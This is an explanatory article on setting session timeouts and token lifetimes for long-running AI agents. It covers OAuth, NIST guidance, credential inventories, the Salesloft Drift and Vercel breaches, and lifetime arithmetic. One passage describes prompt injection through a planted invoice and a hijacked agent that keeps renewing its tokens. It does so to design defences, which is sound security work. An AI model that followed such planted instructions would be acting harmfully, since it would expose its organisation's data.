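# Session timeouts and credential lifetimes for long-running AI agents

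## Sessions, credentials and the limits placed on them

A session timeout limits how long a computer service accepts requests after a single login. A credential lifetime is the time between the issue and expiry of a digital key, such as a token. Administrators have long set both for human users. They now also have to set them for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their own steps towards a goal, and that read data, call other services and change records along the way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that decide and act "with limited human supervision", and most of the difficulty with time limits comes from that limited supervision.

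A run is one continuous piece of work by an agent, from its start to completion or termination. It can take minutes or days. During a long run, the agent needs repeated access to mailboxes, databases and file stores, and somebody has to decide when that access ends. If it ends too early, the agent can't finish its work, but the longer it lasts, the more time a thief has to use stolen credentials and a misbehaving agent has to do damage.

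Suppose a finance manager needs a year of supplier invoices matched against payments. She starts an agent on Friday at 18:00. The job should take 40 hours and finish at 10:00 on Sunday. The agent reads invoices and payments in an accounting service, writes its results to a shared document store, and emails colleagues when an invoice makes no sense. The manager goes home at 18:15.

### How the agent gets in

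Giving the agent the manager's password would be the quickest way to let it in, but it would create the problems that Hardt (2012) describes in *OAuth 2.0*. The application has to store the password, typically in clear text. It gets far more access than its task needs, and the owner can't limit how long that access lasts. To shut out one application, she has to change the password, which shuts out all of them.

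OAuth is the standard that replaces this practice by giving each application credentials of its own. It is also the main method of authorization in the Model Context Protocol, through which many agents reach their tools and data, as Booth and colleagues note. The current draft of its successor, IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2026), merges the 2012 text with later security advice and drops features that proved insecure. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, maintains many of the internet's technical standards.) For the Friday run, the procedure goes like this:

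1. The agent asks for access to the accounting service. The request goes to the issuer, the system that creates, renews and revokes credentials.
2. The issuer checks the manager's identity and she approves the request. She logs in at the issuer directly, so the agent never handles her password.
3. The issuer gives the agent a temporary code as evidence of her approval. The recorded permission itself is the grant, and every later credential rests on it.
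4. The agent trades the code for an access token, the credential it will present with each request.
5. The accounting service checks the token each time and serves or refuses the request. In this role it is an enforcement point.

Some agents skip the second step. Under an arrangement called "client credentials", the agent authenticates as itself, using an authorization that somebody agreed with the issuer beforehand, so no person takes part when it authenticates.

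Access tokens are short-lived so that a leaked one does limited harm. A 40-hour job outlasts them, so the agent usually also has a refresh token, a credential that it sends only to the issuer, never to the accounting service, to obtain new access tokens. When the access token expires, the accounting service returns an error. The agent then presents its refresh token to the issuer, which checks it and supplies a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh token, without anyone contacting the manager.

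Tokens also differ in who can use them. A bearer token works for anyone who holds it, so someone who copies one from a log file gets the agent's access. A key-bound token, which the IETF calls "sender-constrained", works only for a holder who can prove possession of a particular secret key, so a copied token is useless without the key. The IETF recommends key-bound access tokens but does not require them.

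Websites, and agents that operate a web browser, usually depend on a session instead. A session is a period during which a service accepts requests based on an earlier authentication, or check of who is asking. The service typically places a secret in a browser cookie at login and accepts later requests that carry it. A long run may well use tokens for some services and sessions for others.

### Three clocks and an off switch

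Two of the limits apply to sessions. The overall timeout ends a session at a fixed time after login, even if it is still active. The idle timeout ends a session after a period without activity. The service that holds the session enforces both, because it receives the requests and can refuse any that arrive after the session ends.

The issuer sets a credential's lifetime, which runs from issue to expiry. The enforcement point rejects expired access tokens. Refresh tokens are sent only to the issuer, so the issuer also enforces their lifetime.

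A credential's nominal lifetime can be misleading. The IETF gives the example of a refresh token whose expiry is extended for as long as the application uses it at least once every seven days. The token nominally lasts a week, but an agent that runs continuously keeps it valid until somebody intervenes. The effective lifetime is more useful to know, because it is the longest time access can continue, through renewals, without a fresh decision to allow it.

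Revocation ends a credential or a grant before it expires. A person or an automatic rule triggers it, and the issuer carries it out. It has no effect until the enforcement points act on it, and how soon they do depends on how they check tokens. A service that checks a token with the issuer at every request can refuse it at once, but one that only reads the token's signed contents will accept it until it expires. The time between revocation at the issuer and refusal at every enforcement point is the propagation delay.

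These mechanisms run separately, which can surprise people. *Session Management*, a chapter of the digital identity rules from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the common case in which a user logs in to a service through a separate identity provider. The service and the provider keep separate sessions, and ending one does not end the other. If the service's session times out while the provider's is still open, the service can send the user back to the provider and receive a fresh confirmation without anyone typing a password. NIST therefore leaves it to the service to judge whether a confirmation is good enough.

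### The rule for people

NIST has published figures for session limits, but it wrote them for human users. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out how people must authenticate to US government systems, and other organisations may adopt the rules voluntarily. It sorts logins into three assurance levels. The middle one, AAL2, requires two distinct factors, such as a password and a device. Federal agencies must use at least AAL2 wherever they make personal information available online.

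At AAL2, NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* recommends an overall timeout of no more than 24 hours and an idle timeout of no more than 1 hour. NIST requires a definite overall timeout but does not mandate its length at this level, and agencies must document the limits they enforce. At AAL1, the lowest level, NIST recommends an overall timeout of no more than 30 days and leaves the idle timeout optional. At AAL3, the highest, it requires an overall timeout of no more than 12 hours and recommends an idle timeout of no more than 15 minutes.

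In the previous edition, NIST required a new login at AAL2 every 12 hours and after any 30 minutes of inactivity. The 2025 edition doubled both limits and made them recommendations instead of requirements. Temoshok and colleagues list the revision in their change log but give no reason for the longer times. A company policy that still uses the 12-hour and 30-minute limits may well be based on the old text.

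In both editions, the purpose is to confirm that the person is still there. NIST gives the example of a user who has walked away without logging out. NIST's *B.6 Session Management*, a commentary on the older edition, explains that the idle limit is much shorter than the overall one because an attacker has a better chance of taking over a machine left unattended, such as when its user goes to lunch. The idle clock therefore runs from the user's last interaction with that session, and work in another window does not reset it. NIST wanted a password or a biometric check at the repeat login because a physical security key might still be in the machine after its owner has left.

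The 2025 text adds a warning that is important for agents. A service must not treat a valid access token, by itself, as a sign that the user is present. Access and refresh tokens can remain valid long after the login session has ended and the user has left, which is normal in delegated access and does not require an attack.

### Why it fits agents badly

Either AAL2 timeout would end the Friday run's session before the work is finished. At 02:00 on Saturday the agent emails a colleague about a strange invoice and has nothing else to do until the answer arrives at 09:00. The idle timeout ends the session by 03:00, although nothing is wrong. Had the agent stayed busy, the overall timeout would have ended the session at 18:00 on Saturday, with 16 hours of work left. NIST allows the service to warn the user before a timeout so that she can log in again, but on Saturday evening nobody is there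 to see the warning.

An idle timeout can also fail to end a session that should end, which is worse than ending one too early. An agent caught in a loop, retrying the same failed upload every few minutes, never goes idle. Neither does an agent that is copying files for an attacker. A person's inactivity suggests that they have left the computer, and activity suggests that they are still there. Neither inference holds for an agent, and even what should count as activity is open to argument.

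None of this makes the NIST rule a bad one. Temoshok and colleagues specify that a "subject" in their guidelines is a natural person, so the figures were never meant for software. Problems arise when an administrator applies them to an agent because they are readily available. The rule tests whether the user is still present, and in the example she left after fifteen minutes, as intended. For a long run, an organisation needs to establish whether somebody with the authority to decide still wants it to continue, with the access it has.

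Storing the manager's password and second factor where the agent can use them lets it log in again whenever a session ends, so the run survives every timeout. But the repeat login then shows only that the software is working. Sending the manager a prompt each time is more defensible, though NIST has pointed out a weakness in that approach too.

### NIST on the identity of agents

NIST took up the subject in a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which consists largely of questions. How should an organisation issue, update and revoke an agent's keys? Should the data that identify an agent be fixed, or last only as long as a task? How can an organisation give an agent only the access it needs when its actions are hard to predict? Comments closed on 2 April, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) puts the number of formal responses at over 600.

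On 27 August, NIST followed with a first statement of position, *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo that draws on those comments. They mainly call for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. When people lend an agent their own login, nobody can later tell who did what. Fisher and Galluzzo also object to fixed API keys, strings that give anyone who has them access to a service, because these keys don't prove identity, tend to give broad access, and end up unprotected in configuration files and logs. Since many agents exist only briefly, they think an agent's credentials should be as short-lived as the agent. They add that key-bound tokens would protect against many kinds of token theft.

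Human approval is a weaker safeguard when requests are too frequent. Attackers already exploit "MFA fatigue" by sending a victim login prompts until he accepts one to make them stop. An agent that asks too often similarly trains its user to click "allow" to keep the work moving. If the manager is prompted at every timeout, her twentieth approval of a weekend is poor evidence that she considered the request.

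It is hard to say how many organisations fall short of this advice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) repeats figures from an earlier source that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. These second-hand figures deserve caution, though they are consistent with NIST's complaint.

Otsuka and colleagues go further than NIST, arguing that organisations must design identity systems for agents from first principles rather than extend those for humans. Fisher and Galluzzo regard OAuth and related standards as a sound starting point that needs further development. For time limits, NIST's position seems stronger, because expiry, renewal and revocation work the same way whoever holds the token. Only the test of human presence fails to carry over to agents. But Otsuka and colleagues also observe that a credential can verify what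 an agent is without guaranteeing what it will do. This matters for time limits because an agent under an attacker's influence still holds valid credentials.

The NIST post contains no figures in hours or minutes, and most of its advice on credentials concerns theft. Anyone choosing limits for a run also needs to cover failures other than theft.

### Which limit stops which failure

| Failure | Short access-token lifetime | Idle timeout | Overall timeout | Revocation |
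|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies an access token | Yes: the copy stops working at expiry | No, if the thief or the agent keeps the session active | Only at the deadline, and only if the token cannot outlast it | Yes, once someone notices and the propagation delay has passed |
| An attacker hijacks an agent that keeps renewing | No: the agent obtains a new token each time | No: the agent is busy | Yes, at the deadline, if renewal cannot extend it | Yes, if it covers the grant as well as the current token |
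| An agent runs on after its purpose has ended | No, if it goes on renewing | Only if it has really gone quiet | Yes, at the deadline | Yes, if someone remembers the agent |
| The approval is out of date | Only if the issuer rechecks the approval at each renewal | No | Yes, if going on requires a fresh approval | Yes, if the change of circumstances triggers it |

Confusing theft with hijacking is easy and leads to bad settings. A thief uses a copy of the agent's access token from outside the agent, while a hijacker works through the agent itself. Hijackers commonly use prompt injection, in which they plant text in something the agent reads, such as an invoice, and the model follows it as an instruction. When the access token expires, the thief can't renew it, but a hijacked agent presents its refresh token as usual, and the issuer has no reason to refuse.

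A short token lifetime limits how long a stolen token works, but it does not stop a hijacked agent that can renew. If the hijack happens at 23:00 on Friday, 35 hours before the planned finish, an agent with one-hour tokens renews about 35 times before then. Five-minute tokens raise that to about 420 renewals, but the attacker still has all 35 hours. Key-bound tokens do not help either, since the agent has the key. Stopping the agent requires a deadline that renewal cannot extend, or revocation of the grant. Revoking just the current access token delays the attacker only until the agent requests another. A thief who copies a bearer refresh token along with the access token can also renew, so that case belongs in the second row of the table.

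The other two failures can happen without an attacker. The agent might finish the invoices on Sunday morning but keep checking its mailbox for replies every ten minutes, often enough to prevent an idle timeout from ever firing. Or the manager might move to another department while the grant in her name stays in force. The issuer could catch this at renewal, but the OAuth procedure only requires it to check the application and its refresh token. It also checks the manager's current job only if the organisation has set it up to do so.

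Revocation can work in every row, but only if somebody notices, remembers or connects two systems. The overall timeout doesn't depend on anyone being alert on the day, which is the main argument for having one on every run. However, it may come late. A 48-hour deadline would let the Friday job finish with eight hours to spare, but would also give an attacker who got in at 23:00 that evening 43 hours of access.

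## Listing what a long-running agent holds and how long it lasts

A deadline protects an organisation only if it covers every credential the agent can use. A 48-hour limit on one service's session does not affect a key that the agent read from a configuration file, or a token that a sub-agent (a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job) still holds. The organisation therefore has to list what the agent holds before it can choose sensible limits.

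From here on, the example is a bigger job than matching invoices. A company is moving its customer database from one cloud service to another, and an engineer gives the job to an agent at 08:00 on Monday. The migration should take 36 hours and finish at 20:00 on Tuesday. The agent makes two calls a second, or 259,200 over the run, reading from the old database and writing to the new one. It starts four sub-agents, each of which copies a share of the tables. Both databases accept tokens from the same issuer, so the agent needs only one pair of tokens, an access token that lasts one hour and a refresh token that lasts 30 days. Each time the agent uses the refresh token, the issuer resets its expiry to 30 days from that moment.

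### Drawing up the inventory

The engineer who starts the run should make the list, since the agent may not know about everything within its reach.

1. Go through the job and name every service the agent will contact, including the ones that store its logs and results. For each, find the item that makes the service accept the agent: a token, cookie, key, certificate or password.
2. Search the places where software keeps secrets, such as configuration files, browser profiles and environment variables (named values that a program reads when it starts). The agent can use a key it finds there even if nobody meant it to.
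3. Ask each issuer which applications have access to the accounts involved, and compare its answer with the list so far.
4. For each credential, record the issuer, the lifetime, the renewal method, the holder, the reach and anything the credential can create.
5. Add whatever it can create to the list and repeat step 4 until nothing new turns up.
6. Compute the effective lifetime of each entry.

The issuer matters because it is usually the only party that can revoke the credential before it expires. The renewal method shows whether renewal involves a person. Reach is what the credential gives access to, which is often more than the job needs.

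Identifying who holds a token takes more thought. The holder may be the agent, a sub-agent, an outside company that runs the agent, or a credential broker, which keeps the long-lived credentials and gives the agent only short-lived ones. Several programs may also share one token. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* describes an agent that shares a token with two other automations. When the agent is retired, nobody can tell which permissions it used and which the other two still need. The article proposes giving every agent a named owner and a review date from its first day. Its author's company sells a registry for this, but a spreadsheet would be enough for a handful of agents.

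For the migration, the inventory looks like this:

| | Main agent's access token | Refresh token | Sub-agents' access tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's identity service | The same | The same |
| Lifetime | 1 hour | 30 days from last use | 1 hour each |
| Renewal | The agent presents the refresh token | Every use resets the 30 days | The main agent obtains new ones |
| Holder | Main agent | Main agent | One sub-agent each |
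| Reach | All tables in both databases | The issuer only, but through it everything in the grant | The tables assigned to that sub-agent |
| Can create | Nothing further | Any number of access tokens within the grant | Nothing further |

Five access tokens are in use at any time. If all five agents work for the full 36 hours and replace their tokens hourly, the issuer hands out 180 access tokens. The inventory needs only one row per kind of token, because all 180 come from the same refresh token.

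The "Nothing further" entry in the bottom row depends on a decision about the agent's permissions. A migration often has to recreate the database's user accounts, and an agent with permission to do that can create an account with a password that never expires. It could then access the database indefinitely, even though its token lasts only one hour. In the example, the engineer leaves that permission out of the grant and copies the accounts herself. This takes her some time on Tuesday evening, but every credential in the run now depends on the one grant.

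### Computing the effective lifetime

Call the access token's lifetime *a* and the refresh token's lifetime *r*. The effective lifetime depends on how the issuer treats renewal:

- Without a refresh token, access ends after *a*.
- With a refresh token that has a fixed expiry, access can last for *r* + *a*, because the agent can renew just before the refresh token expires and then use the new access token for its full lifetime.
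- With a refresh token whose clock restarts at each use, access has no upper limit, provided the agent renews at least once in every period *r*.
- If the issuer also refuses all renewals after a time *D* from the original approval, access can last for at most *D* + *a*.

The migration's tokens can give access indefinitely, because the issuer only requires the agent to renew at least once every 30 days. The agent renews every hour, so the refresh token won't lapse during the run. A fixed 30-day expiry would limit access to 30 days and one hour. Some issuers also replace the refresh token at each use, which makes a stolen copy easier to detect but doesn't shorten the effective lifetime.

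The agent's access also outlasts the job. The agent renews its access for the last time at 19:00 on Tuesday and finishes the job an hour later. Unless someone revokes the refresh token, it remains valid until 19:00 on a Thursday 30 days after that renewal, which is 719 hours after the job ends. Anyone who uses the token before then, including a thief, starts another 30 days of access.

A credential that can create other credentials has an effective lifetime at least as long as that of the longest-lived credential it can create. For example, a five-minute token that can create a permanent key counts as permanent in the inventory. The inventory should also note long-lived connections, because a connection that the agent opened with a valid token may stay open after the token expires.

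Comparing how long each credential lasts with the length of the task shows how much of the access is surplus. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, imagines an auditor asking about a token that lasts 90 days. The task ended on day 10, the employee behind it left on day 30, and the agent read customer data on day 45. The agent got in because the token was still valid, but that doesn't justify the access. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the arithmetic is sound regardless.

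### What the providers set

The lifetimes below come from the providers' 2025 documentation. Providers change these values and administrators can override several of them, so an inventory should list the values from the organisation's own settings. OAuth token lifetimes are easier to find because the issuer normally returns the lifetime, in seconds, with the token.

| Credential | Default lifetime | Maximum lifetime | How access continues |
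|---|---|---|---|
| AWS temporary role credentials | 1 hour | 12 hours if the administrator allows it; 1 hour if one role is used to enter another | The program asks to enter the role again |
| Microsoft Entra access token | 60 to 90 minutes, chosen at random | 24 hours by policy; up to 28 hours where the service also receives revocation notices | Refresh token, normally 90 days, with a new one at each use |
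| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour | The app signs a new request with its private key, which does not expire |
| GitHub App user token | 8 hours | 8 hours, unless the app's owner turns expiry off | Refresh token, 6 months |
| GitHub personal access token | Chosen by its creator | No limit for the older "classic" type; 366 days for the newer type under the default organisation policy | A person creates another |
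| SPIRE workload certificate | 1 hour | The remaining life of the certificate that signs it, 24 hours by default | SPIRE renews it automatically while the program stays registered |
| OpenAI and Anthropic API keys | No expiry | No expiry | No renewal needed |

Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Entra issue these credentials to programs that use their clouds, and GitHub issues its tokens to programs that work on the code it hosts. SPIFFE is a standard for giving programs their own identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it by issuing short-lived certificates.

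Credentials most commonly expire after an hour by default, but access can last longer if the holder can get new ones. A GitHub App's installation token expires after an hour, but anyone with the app's private key can get another at any time, so the inventory needs a separate row for the key, marked "no expiry". Access through an AWS role likewise lasts as long as the program is allowed to assume the role. The API key has the longest stated lifetime in the table, but the private key behind the one-hour GitHub token gives access for at least as long.

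Even at AWS's 12-hour maximum lifetime, a 36-hour migration needs three sets of credentials. The only credentials that last long enough to avoid renewal are usually those that never expire, which are the worst choice for an unattended run.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is dated 28 July 2026. Under its authorization rules, the server that offers a tool is the enforcement point, the agent's software is the client, and an "authorization server" is the issuer. The issuer may run alongside the tool or belong to someone else. The Model Context Protocol (2026) leaves the issuer's implementation details out of scope, so an engineer has to check the issuer's settings to find out how long a token lasts.

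The protocol's rules on lifetimes are mostly recommendations. Its November 2025 revision advised issuers to keep access tokens short-lived but gave no specific duration. WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026), a vendor's guide to the July revision, also describes the tokens as short-lived and valid for only one MCP server. Arcade, another vendor, mentions 15 minutes as a possible lifetime. An issuer can ignore the advice and hand out 30-day access tokens, which will still work.

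The rules on refresh tokens are more definite, though the issuer still decides whether to grant one. An agent's software can ask for long-lived access by requesting a permission called `offline_access`. Under the Model Context Protocol, the software must not assume that it will get a refresh token in return. Tool servers should not request the permission, because the tool doesn't need the long-lived access that the client wants. Two agents that use the same tool can therefore keep their access for very different lengths of time, and the tool's documentation won't show how long each agent's access lasts.

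A client describes itself when it registers, and the Model Context Protocol's guidance on refresh tokens warns that a malicious program could claim to support them to obtain long-lived access. Issuers can respond with lists of approved domains or reputation checks, but these are optional.

The July revision ties credentials more strictly to their issuer. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, client software must store its registration credentials under the issuer's identifier, must not use them with any other issuer, and must register again if the issuer changes. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, says the client must also check the issuer's identifier when one appears in the reply to an authorization request. A change of issuer requires a new row in the inventory and a check on whether the old issuer's tokens still work.

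Agents that talk to each other may use other protocols, and the credentials they hold depend on which one. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compares three. A2A, which Google introduced, uses OAuth with short-lived tokens, but each agent also stores a private signing key that it replaces periodically. ACP, from the Linux Foundation, accepts bearer tokens and makes stronger checks optional. CORAL relies on keys in blockchain wallets. In the paper's tests of ACP, an attacker could alter messages and extract data because signatures were not mandatory. This is a good reason not to count an optional protection, or a short token lifetime that a protocol only recommends, in an inventory until someone has confirmed that it is in effect.

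### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens connecting Drift to each customer's other systems, most importantly Salesforce, where companies keep their sales and support records. In August 2025 an attacker used those tokens to copy data from Salesforce on a large scale. Google's investigators told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

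Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens, according to notices on Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, date the misuse from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce ended the attacker's access by revoking all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens.

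The tokens' age is harder to establish. Kolhe writes that the issuers had created them months earlier but gives no source, and neither Salesloft nor Larsen and colleagues give issue dates. Whatever their age, expiry did not protect the customers. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, reconstructed the intrusion into its Salesforce account almost minute by minute. The attacker first logged in at 22:14 on 12 August, explored over the next two days, was inactive for nearly 48 hours and returned on 16 August. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes.

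The stolen credential gave the attacker more than four days of access. A one-hour access token would have expired on the first evening, but the attacker had also taken refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News. Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts to limit the life of a compromised session. This is reasonable advice, but it does little against an attacker who can use a refresh token to get new access tokens. An idle limit on the refresh token might not have helped either. If Drift was still using the same token for its ordinary work, that use would have kept it from expiring during the two days when the attacker was inactive.

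The revocation of 20 August also missed several credentials that a full inventory would have listed. The attacker had used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Investigators confirmed this only on 28 August, and Google then revoked those tokens. Some customers had also connected Drift to other services with API keys. Salesloft could not revoke these keys itself, so it had to ask each customer to revoke them at the service concerned. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, when Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion ends.

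The stolen data also contained credentials, because Cloudflare's customers had sometimes pasted keys into support tickets. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 of its own API tokens. It had learned of the breach on 23 August, three days after Salesloft cut the connection, and it replaced the tokens as it found them. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. Revoking Drift's access could not have disabled these tokens, because they came from a different issuer and had their own lifetimes. The reach of an agent that reads support tickets therefore includes any secrets the tickets contain.

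Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce integrations every week, which limits how long a stolen secret works. Weekly replacement would have shortened an intrusion that lasted months, but it would not reliably have stopped an export that took three minutes.

### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

Salesloft knew that it held the tokens, and its customers knew that they used Drift. But in the 2026 breach at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, the credential belonged to a product that Vercel had never bought.

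In June 2025, Context.ai launched an AI office suite for consumers, with agents that could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant this access to the company's Google Workspace, which handles its email and documents.

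The breach at Context.ai began in February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected an employee's computer, according to a timeline by the security company Securonix (2026). In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud environment. It hired investigators, warned one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment down. It did not realise until 19 April, from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. At least 19 days passed between the theft and that discovery. Closing the environment could not disable the stolen tokens, because a token works from anywhere as long as its issuer accepts it.

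The attacker used that token to move from the employee's Google Workspace account to their Vercel account, and from there into an internal environment (Vercel, 2026). There the attacker decrypted customers' environment variables, except those that customers had marked as sensitive. Environment variables often hold API keys and database passwords. Vercel warned customers to replace the exposed secrets before deleting a project or account, because the secrets might still give access to other systems after the deletion.

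The suite launched in June 2025, so the employee's grant was at most about ten months old at the time of the theft. Neither company says when the grant was made, first misused or revoked, so the length of the abuse is unknown and it is unclear what ended the access. An organisation that lacks this information about its own grants will struggle to tell its customers how long they were exposed.

An inventory that started from Vercel's approved suppliers would have missed this grant, because Context.ai was not one of them. Step 3 of the procedure, asking the issuer, could have found it, because Google Workspace lets administrators see which outside applications have access to their users' accounts. Vercel therefore published the Context.ai application's identifier and urged administrators elsewhere to check for it immediately.

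## Choosing the lifetime of an access token

After the inventory, the access token is a good place to start setting limits because the agent sends it with every request, 259,200 times in the migration, and any of those requests could leave a copy somewhere. *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, 2013) lists log files and web proxies among the places where tokens leak. A shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a copy, but it also makes the agent renew the token more often, and renewals can fail. The engineer can estimate both effects with simple arithmetic.

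### What a stolen token allows

Suppose a thief copies the access token but not the refresh token. The damage he can do depends on this product:

calls possible = call rate × the smaller of (remaining lifetime, time to effective revocation)

The time to effective revocation runs from the theft until the service starts refusing the token. It includes the time somebody takes to notice the theft and the time the revocation takes to propagate.

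In the worst case, the thief copies a brand-new token and nobody notices. At the agent's own rate of two calls a second, the thief can then make 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 calls with a one-hour token and 2 × 300 = 600 with a five-minute token. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, half the lifetime remains on average, so the averages are 3,600 and 300 calls.

Suppose an administrator revokes the token ten minutes after the theft, and the databases start refusing it two minutes later. If the token lasts an hour and had at least 12 minutes left when it was stolen, the thief can use it for 12 minutes, or 1,440 calls. A five-minute token would have expired before the revocation, so revoking it makes no difference.

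A service that checks only a token's signed contents can't detect that the token has been revoked, so revocation doesn't shorten the exposure there. AARC's *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes*, a 2026 guideline for research organisations, mentions this gap, and *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revoking tokens that are checked offline as extremely hard or even impossible. For these tokens, only the remaining lifetime limits the exposure.

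The call rate deserves as much attention as the token's lifetime, because a thief can make calls faster than the agent does. At 100 calls a second, a thief could make 360,000 calls in an hour or 30,000 in five minutes. Even the five-minute total is more than four times the number of calls the agent normally makes in an hour. The engineer should therefore estimate exposure using the highest rate the service accepts. If the service has no rate limit, adding one may reduce exposure more than shortening the token's lifetime would.

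Shortening an access token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes would make a quick theft less likely to succeed, but would not rule it out. The attacker in the Salesloft breach copied Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. A token stolen at a random moment has at least three minutes left 95% of the time if it lasts an hour, and 40% of the time if it lasts five minutes.

The largest reductions in exposure come from replacing permanent or very long-lived keys. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked keys, calculates that replacing a 90-day key with a 15-minute token cuts the maximum exposure by a factor of 8,640. A one-hour token already cuts it by a factor of 2,160. Going from an hour to 15 minutes adds only a factor of four and causes most of the extra renewals.

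### What a short lifetime costs

An agent that runs for 36 hours on one-hour tokens uses 36 tokens. The first comes with the original approval, so the agent renews 35 times. With five-minute tokens, it uses 432 and renews 431 times.

Let *p* be the chance that a renewal fails even after retries. The chance that at least one of *N* renewals fails this way is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If we assume for illustration that *p* is 1 in 10,000 and that any such failure breaks the run, about 0.35% of runs break with one-hour tokens and 4.2% with five-minute tokens. An organisation can get its own value of *p* from the issuer's logs. As long as the share of broken runs is small, doubling *p* roughly doubles it.

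| Lifetime | Most calls by a thief at 2 a second | Most calls at 100 a second | Renewals in 36 hours | Runs that break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 600 | 30,000 | 431 | 4.2% |
| 15 minutes | 1,800 | 90,000 | 143 | 1.4% |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 360,000 | 35 | 0.35% |
| 12 hours | 86,400 | 4,320,000 | 2 | 0.02% |

The last two columns count only the main agent's renewals, but the four sub-agents need tokens too. If all five agents renew on the same schedule, a run needs 175 renewals with one-hour tokens and 2,155 with five-minute tokens. If any failed renewal ended the whole run, 1.7% of runs would break with one-hour tokens and 19% with five-minute tokens. These percentages are probably too high, since the main agent could restart a sub-agent that lost its access, but they show how small risks add up when an agent delegates.

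The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they aren't when the issuer goes down. If the issuer is unavailable for 20 minutes and each agent renews only when its token expires, a one-hour token has a one-in-three chance of expiring during the outage. A five-minute token is certain to expire, and its agent then waits 15 to 20 minutes for a new one. With five-minute tokens, the migration can't run for long without the issuer, even if both databases are working.

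Shorter lifetimes also need closer agreement between the issuer's clock and the service's, as Lodderstedt notes. If the service's clock runs 30 seconds ahead of the issuer's, a one-hour token loses less than 1% of its lifetime, while a five-minute token loses 10%. If the clock is five minutes ahead, the service rejects every five-minute token on arrival. A service can allow for such differences by accepting tokens briefly after they expire, but a two-minute allowance extends a five-minute token's lifetime to seven minutes.

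The extra load on the issuer is small for one run. With five-minute tokens, the five agents together request one token a minute on average. A thousand such runs would generate about 17 requests a second, compared with 1.4 for one-hour tokens, and the requests may come in bursts if many runs start at the same scheduled time. Renewals delay each agent very little, since 431 renewals at a fifth of a second each take less than a minute and a half out of 36 hours.

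GitGuardian points out that the arithmetic leaves out the daily work of running the token system. Developers need a working issuer even to test an agent on their own computers, and they take longer to find a fault when it might lie in the token system. GitGuardian believes this is why teams keep using permanent keys. An organisation that sets very short lifetimes without funding that work may end up with more permanent keys hidden in its configuration files.

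### A procedure for choosing

Published recommendations range from a few minutes to several hours. GitGuardian suggests 5 to 15 minutes for agents that work alongside a user, 15 to 60 minutes for routine background jobs, and 1 to 6 hours for some stages of a long autonomous run. WLCG, the computing grid that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends 20 minutes, with a minimum of 5 minutes and a maximum of 6 hours, according to a presentation by AARC. Lodderstedt suggests a few minutes for payments and hours for reading someone's contacts.

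None of these figures fits an unattended migration very well. GitGuardian describes its own as based on general best practice. AARC's guideline excludes multi-step delegation and long sessions where the user is present only at the start, unless ordinary refresh tokens can handle them. The engineer is better off working out a range from the job.

1. Write down what a stranger could do with the token, and separate what the company could undo from what it couldn't. The company can repair overwritten rows in the new database while the old one still exists. It can't take back customer data that somebody has copied.
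2. Remove permission for any single call that would be a disaster. The migration only reads from the old database, so its token should not be able to delete anything there.
3. Decide how many unauthorised calls the company could tolerate. The number should be lower where the harm is irreversible.
4. Find the highest call rate that the service accepts from one token. Divide the tolerable number of calls by that rate to get the longest acceptable lifetime.
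5. Decide what share of runs may break, and use the issuer's failure rate to find how many renewals that allows. This gives the shortest workable lifetime.
6. Choose a lifetime between the two limits.

Suppose the databases accept at most five calls a second from one token, and the company can tolerate 20,000 unauthorised calls. The longest acceptable lifetime is then 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes. If the company accepts that 1% of runs may break because the main agent can't renew, each run can have up to 100 renewals at the assumed failure rate, so each token must last at least 21 minutes. The one-hour token in the example falls within these limits.

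If the tables held medical records, the company might tolerate only 5,000 calls. The longest acceptable lifetime would then be just under 17 minutes, which is below the shortest workable one, so the engineer would have to change something else. Halving the rate limit to 2.5 calls a second would still allow the agent enough calls and would raise the longest acceptable lifetime to 33 minutes. Making renewal more reliable would lower the shortest workable lifetime. Switching to key-bound tokens would justify a longer lifetime.

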